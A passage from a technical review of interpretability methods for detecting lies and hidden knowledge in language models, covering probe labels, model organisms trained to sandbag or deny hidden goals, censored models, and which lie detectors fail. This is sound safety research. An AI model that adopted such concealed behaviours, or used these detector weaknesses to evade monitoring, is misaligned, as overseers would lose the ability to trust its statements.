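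| Unrelated words of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components make the model confident in what it said, whether or not it is true. That conclusion is limited because they kept only examples in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other examples the correct answer raised confidence, and different components were responsible, with no overlap in the top ten. The table is also compatible with confidence partly reflecting the probability the model assigns to an answer, since the model probably considered all four inserted answers less likely than its own.

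They also traced the components that retrieve the facts, and only about three of the top ten matched those for stated confidence. Teplica and colleagues found that the same parts of a network produce knowledge and confidence, but they measured confidence with a P(IK) probe. Both results could hold if a model estimates whether it knows a fact in the same place where it retrieves it, but produces its stated confidence largely elsewhere.

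### Training the stated number to match a probe

Cacioli describes the findings of this research as a readout failure, in which the internal signal exists but the model doesn't report it faithfully when it writes a number. If so, training might teach the model to report it better. Xi, Zhang and colleagues tried this with two reasoning models in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. Using trivia questions, they trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer would be correct, based on the model's activations between its written reasoning and the answer. On new trivia questions, the probe's calibration error for Qwen3-14B was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

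They then had the model write 20 responses to each training question and replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, without changing the reasoning steps or the answer. In one response, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow, and the probe's score of 66 replaced the 85. Another model filtered out responses whose tone clashed with the new number, and they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The next table gives averages over three question sets not used in training.

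| Source of the stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Fine-tuned with the original numbers | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned with empirical accuracy | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned with the probe's scores | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Fine-tuning with the original numbers changed little, so the improvement came from the new labels. The model can evidently learn to state something close to the probe's score, but it also learns the probe's weaknesses. Among several answers to the same question, the probe ranked right above wrong with an AUROC of only about 0.65, so it mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Giving every response to a question the same average score worked slightly better, with a calibration error of 0.099. Confident errors remain after this training, since in a multiple-choice version the probe's average score was still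 0.67 when the model chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options.

Stated confidence can mean different things in different models. One model may give high numbers by default, while another may give numbers that approximate a probe's score because it was trained to do so. If a researcher labels examples by the second model's stated confidence and trains a new probe on those labels, the new probe may only recover the old one.

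### Different examples, different directions

Grouping examples by stated confidence instead of mean log-probability changes which examples enter each group. In Gemma 3 27B, the two measures had a correlation of 0.29. If they were jointly normal, splitting the questions at the median of each measure would give the same label to only 59% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compares four measures on the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions. The user then either asked for the answer again or said it was wrong and suggested a plausible but false alternative. Tran trained the probe on the correctness of the first answers and kept it fixed afterwards.

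| Measure | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after the false suggestion | Average change when asked again | Average change after the false suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.852 | 0.630 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | +0.007 | −0.258 |

On the first answers, verbalized confidence was barely better than guessing, and the other three measures did equally well. One message later, verbalized confidence ranked answers better than the length-normalised probability did. When the user only asked again, the model corrected none of its errors, but its stated confidence fell and the probability of its answer rose. The exact pattern is specific to this model, but the measures also disagreed in four others. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also found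 that how researchers compare verbalized and token confidence can affect which looks better, even for identical answers.

Probes trained on the two kinds of label may also find different directions, though not in every model. In Kumaran's abstention study, the two vectors were distinct in only one of two Gemma models. With an open model, a researcher can check this by labelling the same examples both ways, training a probe on each set of labels, and correlating the two probes' scores on held-out questions. A high correlation means the choice of measure matters little for that model, prompt and position. Researchers can't run this check on a closed model, so the result should remain a claim about the model's stated confidence.

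## Labels that do not rest on output confidence

To support a claim about knowledge or deception, researchers need labels from a source other than the model's confidence. Several sources are available, though almost all still use something from the model's output. They differ in how much researchers must assume about the model. Using a fact written into the prompt as a label requires few assumptions, whereas using the model's written reasoning requires assuming that the reasoning reflects what the model computed.

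### Facts and incentives the experimenter controls

Researchers can use an answer key to label statements as true or false without relying on the model, and can easily do this for thousands of examples. A label for lying also needs evidence of what the model believes, and *Telling FIBS* accepts any of three kinds: the context clearly states the fact, for example in a tool call result; the model reliably states the fact once the researcher removes a pressure to deny it; or the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

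Evidence in the context assumes the least, since the same transcript works for any model able to read it. The paper's dataset has 163,016 such transcripts. Most start from an existing exchange with an honest or deceptive answer, then add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply:

| First answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | true | false |
| Deceptive | false | true |

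If the four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the final word predicts whether the reply is false, so a probe has to relate the two. With Claude Fable 5 as the judge, an estimated 0.74% of the labels were wrong. The main weakness is that the probed models generated almost none of these replies. A model given a false "Yes" as its own reply may represent the text as false without being in the state of a model that generated it.

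Researchers can also vary the incentive to lie and let the model write its own lie. In one test from *Telling FIBS*, models answered each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure, and the researchers kept a question only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint from a supposed answer key that pointed to a different letter. They sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get one reply that followed the hint and one that did not, which left 197 to 601 questions per model. Both replies have the same prompt, so the prompt cannot reveal the label.

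This label still depends partly on output confidence, because it requires ten matching answers, and agreement across samples is a form of output confidence. The test therefore covers only beliefs the model states consistently. An answer key is also evidence, so a model that trusts the key has changed its mind and is not lying. The researchers partly avoided this problem by asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and probing its reply. A "yes" is false whenever the answer changed, even if the key persuaded the model.

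### Crossed designs

A crossed design varies truth independently of the things that usually accompany it. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept a question only if the assistant answered it correctly in all five samples, and counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's default belief. This definition deliberately includes roleplay, so the labels mark replies that are false by the assistant's standards, whether or not they were intended to mislead.

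In the original data every false reply follows a persona prompt, and a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both replies after the same persona prompt. They added three tests that set truth against something else. In one, earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one. In another, the persona privately held a false belief. In the last, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction that the wrong answer followed. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

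| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against persona's belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" after instructed answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
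| Plain true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Plain statements and forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions that the model must answer falsely, and on these the false answer had over 99% of the two options' combined probability. Labeling by confidence would have treated those false answers as the model's firmest.

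The three tests reverse the usual relationship between truth and its rival, but they do not include every combination of the two. In the compliance test, the model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the data contain only "(13)" and "[11]". Every true answer therefore breaks the rule and every false one follows it, so the AUROCs for truth and compliance sum to one, as in Jayabahu's game. A truth AUROC of 0.032 means that the probe ranks answers by compliance almost perfectly. But a score near 1 is ambiguous, because a probe that gave higher scores to rule-breaking answers would also get it. One minimal probe, trained on a single question, scored 0.956 on compliance and 0.000 on the persona's belief. Adding "[13]" and "(11)" in equal numbers would remove the ambiguity, since a probe that responded only to the brackets would then score 0.5.

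Researchers can vary truth independently of another property only if they have thought of that property. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the same persona prompt, so some other property must have affected its output.

Jayabahu's game also varies truth independently of the output symbol. Because the letters changed, the correlation between the prescribed answer and the alphabetical position of its letter stayed between −0.05 and −0.01. Checking that a model uses both letters about equally rules out that it always outputs the same letter, but it could still always give the same answer. A model that always tells rivals "0" will also use both letters, because the letter for "0" changes.

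The version with an inferred bit crosses a different pair of variables, the position of the longer queue and the wording of the rule, so neither predicts the bit alone. One queue is always long and the other short, and the rule sometimes specifies more items and sometimes fewer. A probe trained on two of the four question templates recovered the bit on the other two with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards. Such designs need little computing, but they require tasks simple enough for the researcher to control every variable.

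### Empirical accuracy and its sampling error

Empirical accuracy uses the content of the model's answers but not their probabilities. Researchers must keep the prompt and temperature fixed, since changing either can change the measured accuracy.

If a model's true rate of correct answers is p, the share observed in n independent samples has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 with 10 samples and 0.07 with 50. At a true rate of 0.9, it is 0.09 and 0.04. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Sampling 50 answers to each of 1,000 questions requires 50,000 answers, which takes little compute for one-word answers but a lot for long reasoning.

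When a fact's true rate of correct answers is near the cut-off, its label can remain uncertain even with many samples. Under the Arabic Wikipedia study's 75% rule, a fact with a true rate of 70% counts as known 55% of the time with eight samples and 16% of the time with 100. Extreme results are also uncertain, since a fact with a true rate of 31% will produce no correct answers in eight attempts about one time in twenty.

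Using the observed share itself as the label avoids a cut-off, but the label still contains sampling noise. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12, and estimating each rate from 10 samples adds an average sampling variance of 1/60. Even a probe that recovered every true rate exactly would then explain only 83% of the variance in the labels, an R² of 0.83. With 50 samples, the maximum rises to 96%. A researcher who reports an R² of 0.55 should therefore also report the maximum possible R².

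The same arithmetic applies to belief checks that require identical answers. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, it will pass a five-out-of-five check 59% of the time and a ten-out-of-ten check 35% of the time. The stricter check removes more doubtful beliefs, but it also limits the study to the beliefs the model holds most firmly.

### A vector the researcher adds

In concept injection, the researcher creates the internal state and therefore knows when it is present. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that word. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector in some trials but not in others, and asked whether it detected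 an injected thought. The label for each trial is whether the vector was added, which does not depend on the model's output.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of injection trials. The production models tested reported no injections in 100 trials without one, although a false-alarm rate of 3% would still give that result about one time in twenty. The label records whether a concept was injected, so missed injections and false alarms are easy to count. Scoring still depends on the output, because another model judged whether each reply reported detecting the injection before naming the concept.

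Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the usual answer was "no", to check whether they simply pushed the model towards "yes". The share of "yes" answers did not rise. Lindsey also tested whether the vector made the model more likely to mention the word, with a claimed detection as the easiest way to do so. The detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials when the prompt let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

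The label is certain, but it is unclear how to interpret it. The model also reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, though these had to be as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. The reverse of a concept vector, which has no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the original. Some reports may therefore reflect a general disturbance rather than recognition of a concept. Researchers also dispute what even the correct reports show.

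The method is also better suited to testing what a model reports than to training probes. An added vector stays in the residual stream through the later layers unless something cancels it, so a probe could detect the injection by finding the vector itself. That would reveal nothing about how the model represents its own thoughts. The researcher needs access to the activations and has to search over layers and strengths, because too strong a vector makes the replies incoherent.

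### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Researchers can choose what a model lies about by training it to keep a secret, but it is only lying if it really holds the belief it conceals. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. The makers of three families had checked only the behaviour, for example that a model did worse unless the prompt contained a password. There was some evidence for three other families, such as hints about a secret word that never appeared in training, but this could still reflect a learned association between inputs and outputs. The evidence was strongest for a family trained to assume that the user is male or female and to deny it, but one version that was supposed to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time.

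The underlying model can also be a source of error. Researchers have often built model organisms on Llama 3.3 70B. Without any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. When a model like Llama denies or admits a secret, its answer may be weak evidence of what it believes.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours, such as fabricating citations on AI safety or deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt, collected the base model's replies to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model edit the replies for consistency. They then trained the organism on the edited replies without the system prompt. The trained organism mentions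 its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answers.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) instils beliefs by training on synthetic documents instead. How consistently the documents asserted the false fact mattered much more than how credible their sources appeared.

Cooney and colleagues verified the beliefs by discarding every reply whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. The training data included written reasoning, so the organisms might have learned only to imitate it. The researchers therefore also tested them on held-out tasks where the belief was relevant but not asked about. The gender organisms applied the trained gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for the best earlier male version. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. A model can complete many of these tasks properly without using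 the belief, so even a perfect organism would score below 100%.

They then tested four lie detectors on the organisms and on ordinary prompted lies by the same base models. The first three rows give medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
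| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Model that judges the written reasoning | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |

For the first three detectors, the researchers chose a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. The AUROCs fell less than the balanced accuracies, so part of the failure comes from thresholds that no longer fit. Training doesn't explain every drop. When an untrained Qwen model followed the gender system prompt, the instruction probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already at chance (0.50 and 0.51). The "did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85 there, so training probably caused its later decline.

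The judge's 0.82 is harder to interpret, because verifying a belief is a form of lie detection. Suppose an organism lies in 100 replies and its reasoning reveals the belief in 60 of them. The filter keeps those 60. A judge that catches 57 of them appears to detect 95% of lies, but if it misses the other 40, its real rate is 57%. A detector that reads activations doesn't get this advantage, and scoring it on the 40 discarded lies would require another way to verify them. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their verification favours the judge.

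Later results show that the low probe scores were partly due to the probes used. On the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms, a probe from *Telling FIBS* that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. These lies also had to show in the reasoning. In a further test, the researchers removed the reasoning, added an eighth organism, and asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully. The probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, but so did the organism's own log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes", which is a form of output confidence.

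The eighth organism applies a crossed design to trained beliefs. It promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, but it denies this goal to all users. The denial should be true for free users, since the model recommended Bird Labs to them in 0 of 159 test conversations. At a threshold with 2% false positives, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones. The denials look alike, so their text alone could not produce this difference. However, the probe's AUROC for free users was still 0.75, so it partly separated their denials from denials of unrelated goals.

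The probe did worst on the model organism that underperforms at maths, with an AUROC of only 0.63. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when no maths is in view, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained one of its deliberately wrong answers. This is reasonable, but the wrong answer also puts evidence of the behaviour into the context, which may make the denial easier to detect whatever the model believed before. And if researchers doubt a label whenever the probe fails, no result can show that the probe is wrong. They need to decide how they will verify the belief before they see the probe's score.

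### Models trained to withhold facts

Some released models already withhold facts they know, so researchers don't have to give them a secret to keep. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two of these models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which often refuse to answer or give false answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The researchers wrote 960 questions on 12 topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and tested on 90 of them. For the answer key, they took facts from 20 replies per question by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model, which left over 1,500.

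The models occasionally stated these facts, which was the first evidence that they knew them. Across ten ordinary replies per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts. After training on examples of general honesty that did not mention the censored topics, it revealed 73%. The training could not have taught it those facts, so it must have known them already. The model may not know the other 27%, or it may still be withholding them. This evidence shows that a model can state a fact in some context, which is weaker than showing that it believed the fact while denying it.

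To test lie detectors, Casademunt and colleagues called a reply truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half of the facts and contradicted none. They called it untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half of the facts, even if it contradicted none. They left out replies on which these measures conflicted. An evasive reply, or one from a model that didn't know the answer, can therefore count as untruthful.

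The probes were trained on 306 pairs of identical statements, one after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. They did nearly as well on the smaller model as prompting that model to judge its own reply as if another model had written it, but did worse than this self-judgement on the larger model. Self-judgement came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, so the censored models could usually identify their own false statements. These results favour self-judgement over probing, although a probe takes less compute to run.

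*Telling FIBS* used the same questions and reported AUROCs of at least 0.98 for its probes on every model with 9 billion parameters or more. But this result covers only extreme cases, because the paper kept only replies that a judge scored above 90 or below 10 for falsehood. It left out the other 81% to 92% of each model's replies. Researchers do not have to create natural censorship, but it covers few topics, and its labels depend on another model's account of the facts.

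### Labels from written reasoning

Written reasoning can reveal an intention that neither the facts nor the answer would show. Asad and colleagues used a judge that marked a reply as deceptive for any of three reasons: the model planned to mislead without being told to, planned to mislead because of an instruction, or gave reasoning that contradicted its answer in a way that suggested deliberate misrepresentation. The judge did not count a reply as deceptive if the model considered deception and then rejected it, so a study of temptation would need to label those replies separately. The judge also had to choose "none" when the evidence was unclear, which put all doubtful cases in the honest group.

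These labels depend on the model writing out its reasoning and on that reasoning being faithful. In Cooney and colleagues' experiments, the judge was much less accurate on prompted lies when it had only the answer to read. Its balanced accuracy was 0.98 for Kimi K2.6, which reasons in writing, but 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 for Gemma 3 27B, which don't.

Faithfulness is harder to check. A model may leave out of its reasoning something that influenced its answer, or write a plan that had no effect on the answer. *Telling FIBS* points to incidents in which developers accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning, which could teach a model to write what graders like. Smith and colleagues consider labels from reasoning sound for current models but doubt that these labels will remain sufficient.

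Even faithful reasoning can leak the label to a probe. In the test with hints, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of replies that followed the hint and in 60% to 74% of replies that did not, so a probe with access to the reasoning could succeed partly by detecting the mention. Researchers should label from the full transcript, then delete the reasoning and record the activations again.

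### Choosing and combining labels

| Source of the label | What it takes from the output | Main error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts, prompts and incentives | Nothing for truth; repeated answers for belief | The model may not believe what the label assumes | Low, but tasks must be simple |
| Crossed design | Only checks on behaviour | Rivals the researcher did not think of | Careful construction |
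| Empirical accuracy | Whether each answer is correct | Sampling noise; lucky guesses | Many samples per question |
| Added vector | Nothing for the label; replies for scoring | The vector may not match a natural state | Access to activations |
| Verified model organism | Reasoning and behaviour on other tasks | A reflex instead of a belief; only readable lies survive | Training and verification |
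| Censored model | Answers obtained in other ways | Ignorance or evasion counted as lying | Low, but few topics |
| Written reasoning | The reasoning itself | Plans the model did not write down | A judge, with human checks |

Two labels with different errors can be more useful than one good label. Suppose a researcher wants to test a lie probe on a customer-service model. A tool tells the model how many units are in stock, and the prompt rewards it for preventing cancellations. One label records whether the reply contradicts the tool. It counts misreadings as lies. The other records whether the written reasoning contains a plan to mislead. It misses lies that the model doesn't plan in writing. Suppose 1,000 replies divide as follows:

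| | Plan to mislead | No such plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reply contradicts the tool | 180 | 70 |
| Reply agrees with the tool | 20 | 730 |

The labels agree on 910 replies. To examine the 70 false replies without a plan, the researcher runs each prompt 20 more times without the reward. Suppose the model still misreports the stock on 40 of the prompts and gets the other 30 right every time. This suggests that the 40 original replies were mistakes and the 30 were lies. If that reading is correct, there are 210 lies. The tool label alone would have marked 250 replies as lies, including the 40 mistakes. The reasoning label alone would have missed 30 lies and marked 20 accurate replies as lies.

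The researcher can train the probe on the 910 replies where the labels agree, with the reasoning deleted, but should not discard the rest. They show what the probe has learned:

| Test group | A probe for lying | A probe for falsehood | A probe for written plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 false replies, correct without the reward | High | High | Low |
| 40 false replies, also wrong without the reward | Low | High | Low |
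| 20 accurate replies with a plan | Low | Low | High |

All three probes would score perfectly on the 910 agreed replies. The 20 accurate replies also need reading by hand, because some may mislead by omission, which is deception but not lying.

The remaining 180 replies may not be lies even though the labels agree, because both labels will be wrong if the model treats the task as fiction. To check for this, the researcher could rerun these prompts with a customer who can already see the stock figure. A model that is only playing a part may still misreport the number.

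## Testing whether a probe reads more than confidence

Even when its labels come from an answer key, a probe can score well by reading confidence, because confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Several checks can expose this. Some need only saved outputs and activations, so it makes sense to run those first and interventions on the model last.

### Predict the label from the output alone

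The researcher first builds a baseline predictor that uses only the answer's probability, the entropy, the margin and the answer's length. Length is included because long answers tend to have low probabilities regardless of what the model has learned. A second predictor uses the same inputs plus the probe's score. The researcher compares the two on new questions by log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the correct label. If adding the probe's score doesn't lower the loss, the experiment provides no evidence that the probe reads anything beyond confidence.

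In the thousand-question example, the model knew 450 of the 650 high-confidence answers and 50 of the 350 low-confidence ones. A baseline that uses only confidence predicts "known" with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.14, for a log loss of 0.54. Adding the idealised confidence probe leaves the loss at 0.54, because its score contains only information the baseline already uses, whereas adding the idealised knowledge probe reduces the loss to 0.

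Write O for the output features, S for the probe's score and Z for the hidden property. The quantity of interest is

I(Z; S | O) = L\*(O) − L\*(O, S)

where L\* is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach with those inputs. This difference, measured in nats, is the information that S adds to O. It is zero only if S adds nothing.

Real predictors fall short of L\*, so a gain can also mean that the baseline was too simple. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose O is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the label is positive with probability 0.5 when O is 0 and 0.73 otherwise. The predictions of a logistic regression on O can only rise or only fall as O increases, so its best prediction here is a constant. Adding O² lowers the loss by 0.026 nats, although O² contains no information beyond O. The log-odds of "True" can behave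 like O, since large positive and large negative values both indicate a confident answer. A baseline that uses log-odds should therefore also include their absolute value, or be flexible enough to learn it.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* made this kind of comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. It estimated how strongly each answer to a problem written in words depended on the parts of the network the model uses for problems written in digits. It then entered this "circuit loading" into one regression with two probes, the answer's mean log-probability, and the next-token entropy.

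| Language of the problem | Variance in correctness explained by circuit loading | By entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Circuit loading remained significant in all three languages and matched or beat both probes, which the researchers had trained on problems written in digits. It therefore added information beyond the output measures, but entropy alone, which needs no access to activations, was at least as informative. The regression also used only linear terms, so part of circuit loading's contribution could reflect a nonlinear relationship between entropy and correctness.

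### How often the usual comparison is wrong

Liang and colleagues measured how often such comparisons show a gain when none exists. They used image classifiers instead of language models, and their internal signal was a set of "routing" values, which summarise how a network directs information through its layers. For each of six networks, they kept the real outputs and routing values but replaced the labels marking whether the network was right.

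The researchers fitted a logistic function on 5,000 images to convert the network's confidence into a chance of being right. They then used this function to draw new labels for another 5,000 images. An image with a chance of 0.8 got the label "right" with probability 0.8, regardless of the network's actual answer. Routing could therefore contain no information about the new labels beyond confidence. The researchers compared a probe that used the outputs with a probe of the same size that also used routing. They counted a gain if the 95% intervals for two measures of loss both lay above zero.

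| Comparison | False gains |
|---|---|
| Small neural network, confidence as the only output feature | 308 of 600 |
| Small neural network, four sets of output features | 528 of 1,920 |
| Small neural network, real routing against shuffled routing | 308 of 1,920 |
| The same, shuffled only among images with similar outputs | 293 of 1,920 |
| Logistic regression, four sets of output features | 0 of 1,920 |
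| Conditional permutation test, both kinds of probe | 59 of 3,840 |

The false gains in the first two rows came from an early-stopping option the researchers had switched on. It ended training once the neural network's validation accuracy stopped improving and kept the most accurate version, but the researchers scored that version by log loss. Accuracy ignores how far a prediction is from 0.5, so the software often kept a version of the baseline whose probabilities were still poor. In a controlled rerun, the chosen baseline came from epoch 18 on average when selected by accuracy and epoch 56 when selected by log loss. The probe with routing changed much less, from epoch 37 to 42. Selecting by log loss from the same training runs reduced the false gains from 50 of 120 to none. When random noise replaced routing, a second program produced 80 false gains in 120 if it selected by accuracy and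 none if it selected by log loss.

Choosing by log loss removed all 528 false gains in the main test, but the repaired comparison missed weak signals. Liang and colleagues planted a signal worth about 0.005 nats in two settings and ran 20 trials in each. The repaired comparison detected it in none of them. The conditional permutation test, which Berrett and colleagues introduced in 2020, detected it in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other, and gave one false alarm in 40 trials without a signal.

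The test compares the real routing values with plausible substitutes. The researchers first model how routing varies with the outputs, without using any labels. They then reassign the routing values among the images 79 times, favouring assignments that suit each image's outputs, and refit the probe each time. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of reassignments whose gain is at least the real one) / 80

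A result counted as a signal only if p was at most 0.025 for both measures of loss, so at most one reassignment could match the real gain on each. An ordinary shuffle tests a different hypothesis because it breaks the link between routing and the outputs as well as the link to the labels. The conditional test's weak point is its model of routing. With the real correctness labels, the test found evidence in 12 of 176 combinations of network family, probe and output features, but four of those results disappeared under other models of routing.

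A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so it is much harder to model than a handful of routing values. For a language model, it would be more practical to train the probe on separate data and test only its score. If the score adds information, the activations must contain that information, but a null result would not show that they lack it. Logistic regression avoided the O² problem here, where the labels followed a logistic function of confidence. Real labels may not follow one, and the problem can then return.

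### Compare answers given with equal confidence

A gain in log loss is hard to interpret, and it may come from questions where the model's output confidence already predicted correctness fairly well. The researcher can instead test the probe only on answers the model gave with high confidence. If the probe can't tell right answers from wrong ones in that group, it adds nothing in the cases where it would be most useful.

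Gorbett and colleagues made this comparison on the half of the claims for which each model's probability of "Yes" was furthest from 0.5. On simple true-or-false statements, their logistic probe ranked claims better than the model's own confidence did for all fifteen models, although some of the margins round to zero. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, won for eleven. On TruthfulQA both probes won for every model. The table gives the logistic probe's AUROC minus that of confidence for some of the models:

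| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | +0.54 | +0.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 | +0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.35 | +0.32 |
| Llama 8B | +0.00 | +0.25 |
| Llama 70B | +0.00 | +0.12 |
| Llama 405B | +0.02 | +0.06 |

On the longer texts, where confident answers were usually right, the probe could add little to confidence. On one set of 277 claims, it scored 0.22 lower than confidence for the base version of Qwen3 8B.

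The largest margins between probe and output may overstate a model's hidden knowledge. Gemma 4 31B is unlikely to have much more hidden knowledge than Llama 8B about which of two numbers is larger. Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on labelled claims but used the models' outputs unadjusted, without the chat format or written reasoning. A model that needs either one to answer well would give poor outputs, and its probe would look impressive by comparison.

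Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, counted the errors that a probe catches and confidence misses. Carmichael trained the probe on Wikipedia text to predict how badly a model would do on the next token, then applied it unchanged to three models on reading comprehension, medical questions and TruthfulQA. The probe and low confidence each flagged 20% of the answers. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, the probe alone caught 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. In the other two, both with Phi-3 Mini, it alone caught 6.6% and 4.1%.

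Random flags might catch about as many of the errors that low confidence misses as the probe does. Qwen 2.5 7B gets 40% of the medical questions wrong, so a monitor that flags 20% of the answers can catch at most half of the errors. If low confidence caught that half, random flags would catch a fifth of the rest, or 10% of all errors. If low confidence did no better than chance, random flags would catch a fifth of the remaining 80%, or 16%. The probe caught 13.4% for this model and task, which is between the two. Carmichael did calculate a random baseline for predicting text with GPT-2, where random flags caught 13.0% and the probe caught 14.4%. Among confidently wrong answers on TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.57. Gorbett and colleagues' probes did better on that dataset, but they were trained on claims labelled true or false.

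Suppose a researcher has 500 confident answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the probe flags 75 of them. For comparison, the researcher also flags 75 answers at random and the 75 with the lowest confidence within this group:

| Which 75 answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probe scores for "wrong" | 35 | 40 | 35% | 47% |
| Lowest confidence | 30 | 45 | 30% | 40% |
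| Random, on average | 15 | 60 | 15% | 20% |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the probe flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. The probe does much better than random flagging, but most of its advantage could come from the differences in confidence that remain among "confident" answers. Using a narrower band of confidence would reduce those differences. The probe fails the test if it catches no more errors than the rule that flags the lowest-confidence answers.

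Matching on confidence can also introduce bias. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the result can create bias as well as remove it. The paper is about human studies in which researchers equalise performance before they compare self-knowledge.

To see how this could happen with a probe, suppose a model knows half of the answers, half of the questions have familiar wording, and the two are unrelated. The model is confident if it knows the answer, if the wording is familiar, or both. When it is confident, it knows the answers to all of the unfamiliar questions but only half of the familiar ones. A probe that detects only unfamiliar wording would therefore have an AUROC for knowledge of 0.75 on the confident answers, compared with 0.5 over all the questions. The probe adds information to confidence, but it doesn't detect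 knowledge. Researchers should therefore report the probe's score on all the questions as well as on the matched ones.

### Regress confidence out

Regression uses every answer, not just the confident ones. The researcher fits one line that predicts the probe's score from confidence and another that predicts the label from confidence, then correlates the residuals. If this partial correlation is close to zero, the probe's success came from whatever its score shares with confidence.

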